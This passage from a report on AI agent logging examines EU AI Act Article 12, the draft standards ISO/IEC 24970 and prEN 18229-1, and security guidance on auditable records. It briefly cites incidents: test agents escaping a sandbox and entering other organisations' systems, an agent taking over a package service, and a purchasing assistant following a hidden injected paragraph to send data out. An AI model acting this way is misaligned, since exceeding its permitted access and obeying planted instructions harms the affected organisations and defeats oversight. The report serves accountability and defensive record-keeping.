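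Systems already on the market before the starting date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after it. A hiring system that goes on sale in October 2027 could therefore stay outside the logging rules for years. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies and regulators may disagree about whether giving an agent a new model or an extra tool is a significant change. A record of component versions would at least show what changed and when.

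The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It does not cover people who use AI for purely personal activities, so the gym customer whose assistant removed someone else from a waiting list would have had no duty to keep a log.

The EU AI Act's most disputed exclusion is the one for research. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The dispute became urgent after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems during tests.

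Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes that report, says the Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The Office's questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month.

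Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers argue the research exemption puts such tests beyond the Act's reach. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models may fall under the Act even if their developers never release them. The exception for real-world testing does not clearly settle the matter. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an agent that escaped from a sandbox does not easily fit that definition.

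Even if the Commission wins this argument, Article 12 is unlikely to apply to tests like OpenAI's, because a hacking test run inside an AI company is not on the list of high-risk uses. The dispute is about the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, under which providers of the most capable ones must assess risks, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents. The company would have to decide what records it needs to meet those duties.

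### The draft standards

Two technical standards are meant to turn Article 12 into engineering requirements. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act.

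Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was ready when Smith wrote in June 2026. The first had reached its final draft, and the second had gone to national standards bodies for comment. In mid-November, *Artificial intelligence*, from Germany's standards body DIN, still listed the adoption of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project. The planned publication dates are 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If the committees meet these dates, companies will have about six months to adapt before the first duties apply.

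Both standards will be voluntary. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a product made to that standard meets the corresponding legal requirements. A company that uses another method has to show that its method satisfies the law.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, groups the triggers for a log entry like this:

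| Group | Events that trigger a record |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, transmission of user information |
| Automated monitoring | Attacks on the model, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended field, changes in the model's performance over time |
| Human oversight | Interventions by the people who supervise the system |

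The provider chooses which events to log based on their risk. A log entry can contain the time, its source component or user, an event-type code, the data itself and a severity level. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, says the draft requires user identifiers where privacy rules permit, and detailed information on errors, including retries and escalation.

This emphasis on errors would be little help with the purchasing assistant. The 09:14 message produced no error, and the log would contain a "possible attack" entry only if a detector had recognized the hidden paragraph. The clerk's instruction would count as a user request, but it was harmless.

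Other parts of the draft would help more. Providers must explain in their technical documentation how they decided which events to log and what happens if the log runs out of memory. An auditor can examine that explanation before an incident. Another clause covers monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which addresses the kind of failure that left OpenAI's audit log incomplete for three months.

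CEN's draft standard *prEN 18229-1* defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. A missing approval could therefore count as an event, although most logs record only things that happened. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft would also require the provider to keep logs until someone could identify that harm and its cause, which might take much longer than six months.

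However, its definition of harm is narrow for security purposes. It covers injury to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights, and includes damage to property only if that can lead to one of these. A leak of personal data could qualify, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but the theft of a company's product designs might not. A provider that followed the standard closely could decide it didn't need to log the events that would reveal such a theft.

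### Records of how people and AI share work

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events (inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors) are not enough when people and AI make decisions together. According to the paper, many serious failures come instead from confusion about who is responsible for what, or from formal human checks that have no real effect.

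The paper proposes six additional records. Two of its terms come from the study of conversation: grounding means establishing that both sides understand something in the same way, and repair means correcting a misunderstanding. For an invented recruiter who uses AI to rank applicants, the records might look like this:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Transfer of authority | At 10:02 the recruiter lets the system reject applicants without review |
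| Declared and observed role | The system is "advisory", but the recruiter followed its ranking in 198 of 200 cases |
| Oversight checkpoint | The recruiter opened 3 of 40 rejected applications |
| Repair | The recruiter corrects the system's misreading of a career break |
| Grounding | The system restates the required experience and the recruiter confirms it |
| Owner of the final decision | Recruiter 2207 |

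A log of the model's outputs could show all 40 rejections without showing that the recruiter had read only three of the applications.

The paper also applies its scheme to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. A transcript was enough to show what the chatbot had told him. The proposed records would also have shown what role the airline had given the chatbot and who was accountable for its statements.

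These records are useful, but the evidence for them comes from one invented hiring process and one real case. The paper also claims that ordinary logs are insufficient to comply with Article 12 in such workflows, which is debatable because the article lists purposes for logging but doesn't mention roles or checkpoints. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12, and finds a stronger basis for requiring more in Article 14, which requires that people can understand a high-risk system, intervene and override it. A company will struggle to prove that its oversight worked if its records don't show whether people could do this.

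A company described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) installed Langfuse, a tool for tracing AI applications, partly to prepare for Article 12. A team member said they could now "trace exactly what happened", but the tool recorded only which customer organisation had used the system, not which person. The paper counts this as a gap because Article 12 requires the names of people who verify results. That requirement covers only remote biometric identification, so many other high-risk systems might have the same gap and still comply.

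Decisions are harder to reconstruct in systems with several agents. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that each agent holds part of the evidence, so no single log contains the whole decision. Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not mention the trace identifiers that would link these logs.

### Guidance written for security

The AI Act was written mainly to protect people from unsafe or unfair systems. Guidance from security organisations deals more directly with manipulated and over-permissioned agents, but none of the following is binding:

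- On 1 May CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft by Booth and colleagues covers agent identity.
- MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, includes logging of a model's inputs and outputs as mitigation AML.M0024.
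- OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications can help a company decide what its logs need to reveal, but it is not a specification for log records.

The AI industry's advice is looser. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies using agents keep audit logs "where appropriate". It calls the harness a natural place for logging because the agent's actions pass through it. It also warns that monitoring designed for actions started by people may be inadequate for long tasks involving several agents.

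Voluntary guidance can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract. For instance, a company that buys an agent could require the seller to record each approval, even if no law does. The contract should name the exact fields to record, because the two sides could disagree about whether "best practice" includes an approval record.

### Purposes or lists of fields

Article 12 of the AI Act sets out the purposes logs must serve instead of listing the fields every high-risk system must record, so it can cover tool descriptions, agent memory and delegation between agents without an amendment. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a list of fields written then would probably have left these out.

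The disadvantage is that an inspector can't tell whether a log serves its purpose just by reading it. If a high-risk system's log lacked the "actor" field, as the entries OpenAI restored did, the provider might argue that the remaining fields were enough to monitor the system, and a regulator might disagree. A rule requiring logs to identify the actor would settle the question.

Companies and researchers are already writing lists of required log fields, which the law does not provide. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool that looks for gaps in compliance with the Act, treats six fields as mandatory: system identifier, time, input reference, output, operator identifier and risk flags. Article 12 contains no such list, so a log could lack one of them and still be lawful. Even a log with all six could omit the permissions that applied to an action. The tool's retention check has a clearer legal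 basis, because it compares the company's stated retention period with the six months in Article 19.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a more detailed list for agents that write software. Both work at JFrog, which sells Artifactory, the package service that OpenAI's agents took over. Their scheme creates a signed record linking each code change to the agent sessions that produced it. Software can then block the release of any change whose record is missing or invalid. They describe the design but report no tests of it in operation.

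Their list requires the session log to name the harness and its version, but the agent's identity and the model are optional. The signed record must name an accountable owner but need not name a human reviewer. A change could therefore pass a check for mandatory fields even if nobody knew which model had written it.

The next table compares these documents on five kinds of record an investigator needs. "Depends on risk" means the provider decides after assessing the system's risks.

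| Document | Authority | Origin of inputs | Destination of data | Component versions | Log integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, most high-risk systems | Not named | Not named | Not named | Only through the duty to help identify substantial modifications | Not named |
| Article 12, remote biometric identification | People who verified the result | Matching input and database searched, but not where the input came from | Not named | As above | Not named |
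| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | User identifiers where privacy permits | Depends on risk | A trigger for transmission of user information | Component identifiers | Organisation must identify its integrity requirements |
| prEN 18229-1, 2026 draft | Depends on risk; reviewers for remote biometric identification | Depends on risk | Depends on risk | Logs must help show that the system matches the version sold | Clause on log protection |
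| *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, six added records | Transfers of authority and owner of the final decision | Not included | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Kainan and Hershman | Owner; reviewer optional | Context documents, optional | In tool arguments, if the harness recorded them | Harness required; model optional | Signature reveals edits but does not prevent deletion |

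None of these laws, standards or guidance documents explicitly requires a record of the permissions an agent had when it acted. Few research methods record these permissions either, so it may be a long time before a standard requires companies to do so.

It makes sense for the law to state what logs are for and for standards to list the fields, because committees can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend an act. Even with a good list, the logs need a practical test, because a field can be empty or wrong. An inspector could stage an incident like the purchasing assistant's and ask the company to identify, from its logs alone, who gave the instruction, where the outside address came from and what data was sent out. Inspectors could keep using these questions as agents and the required fields change.
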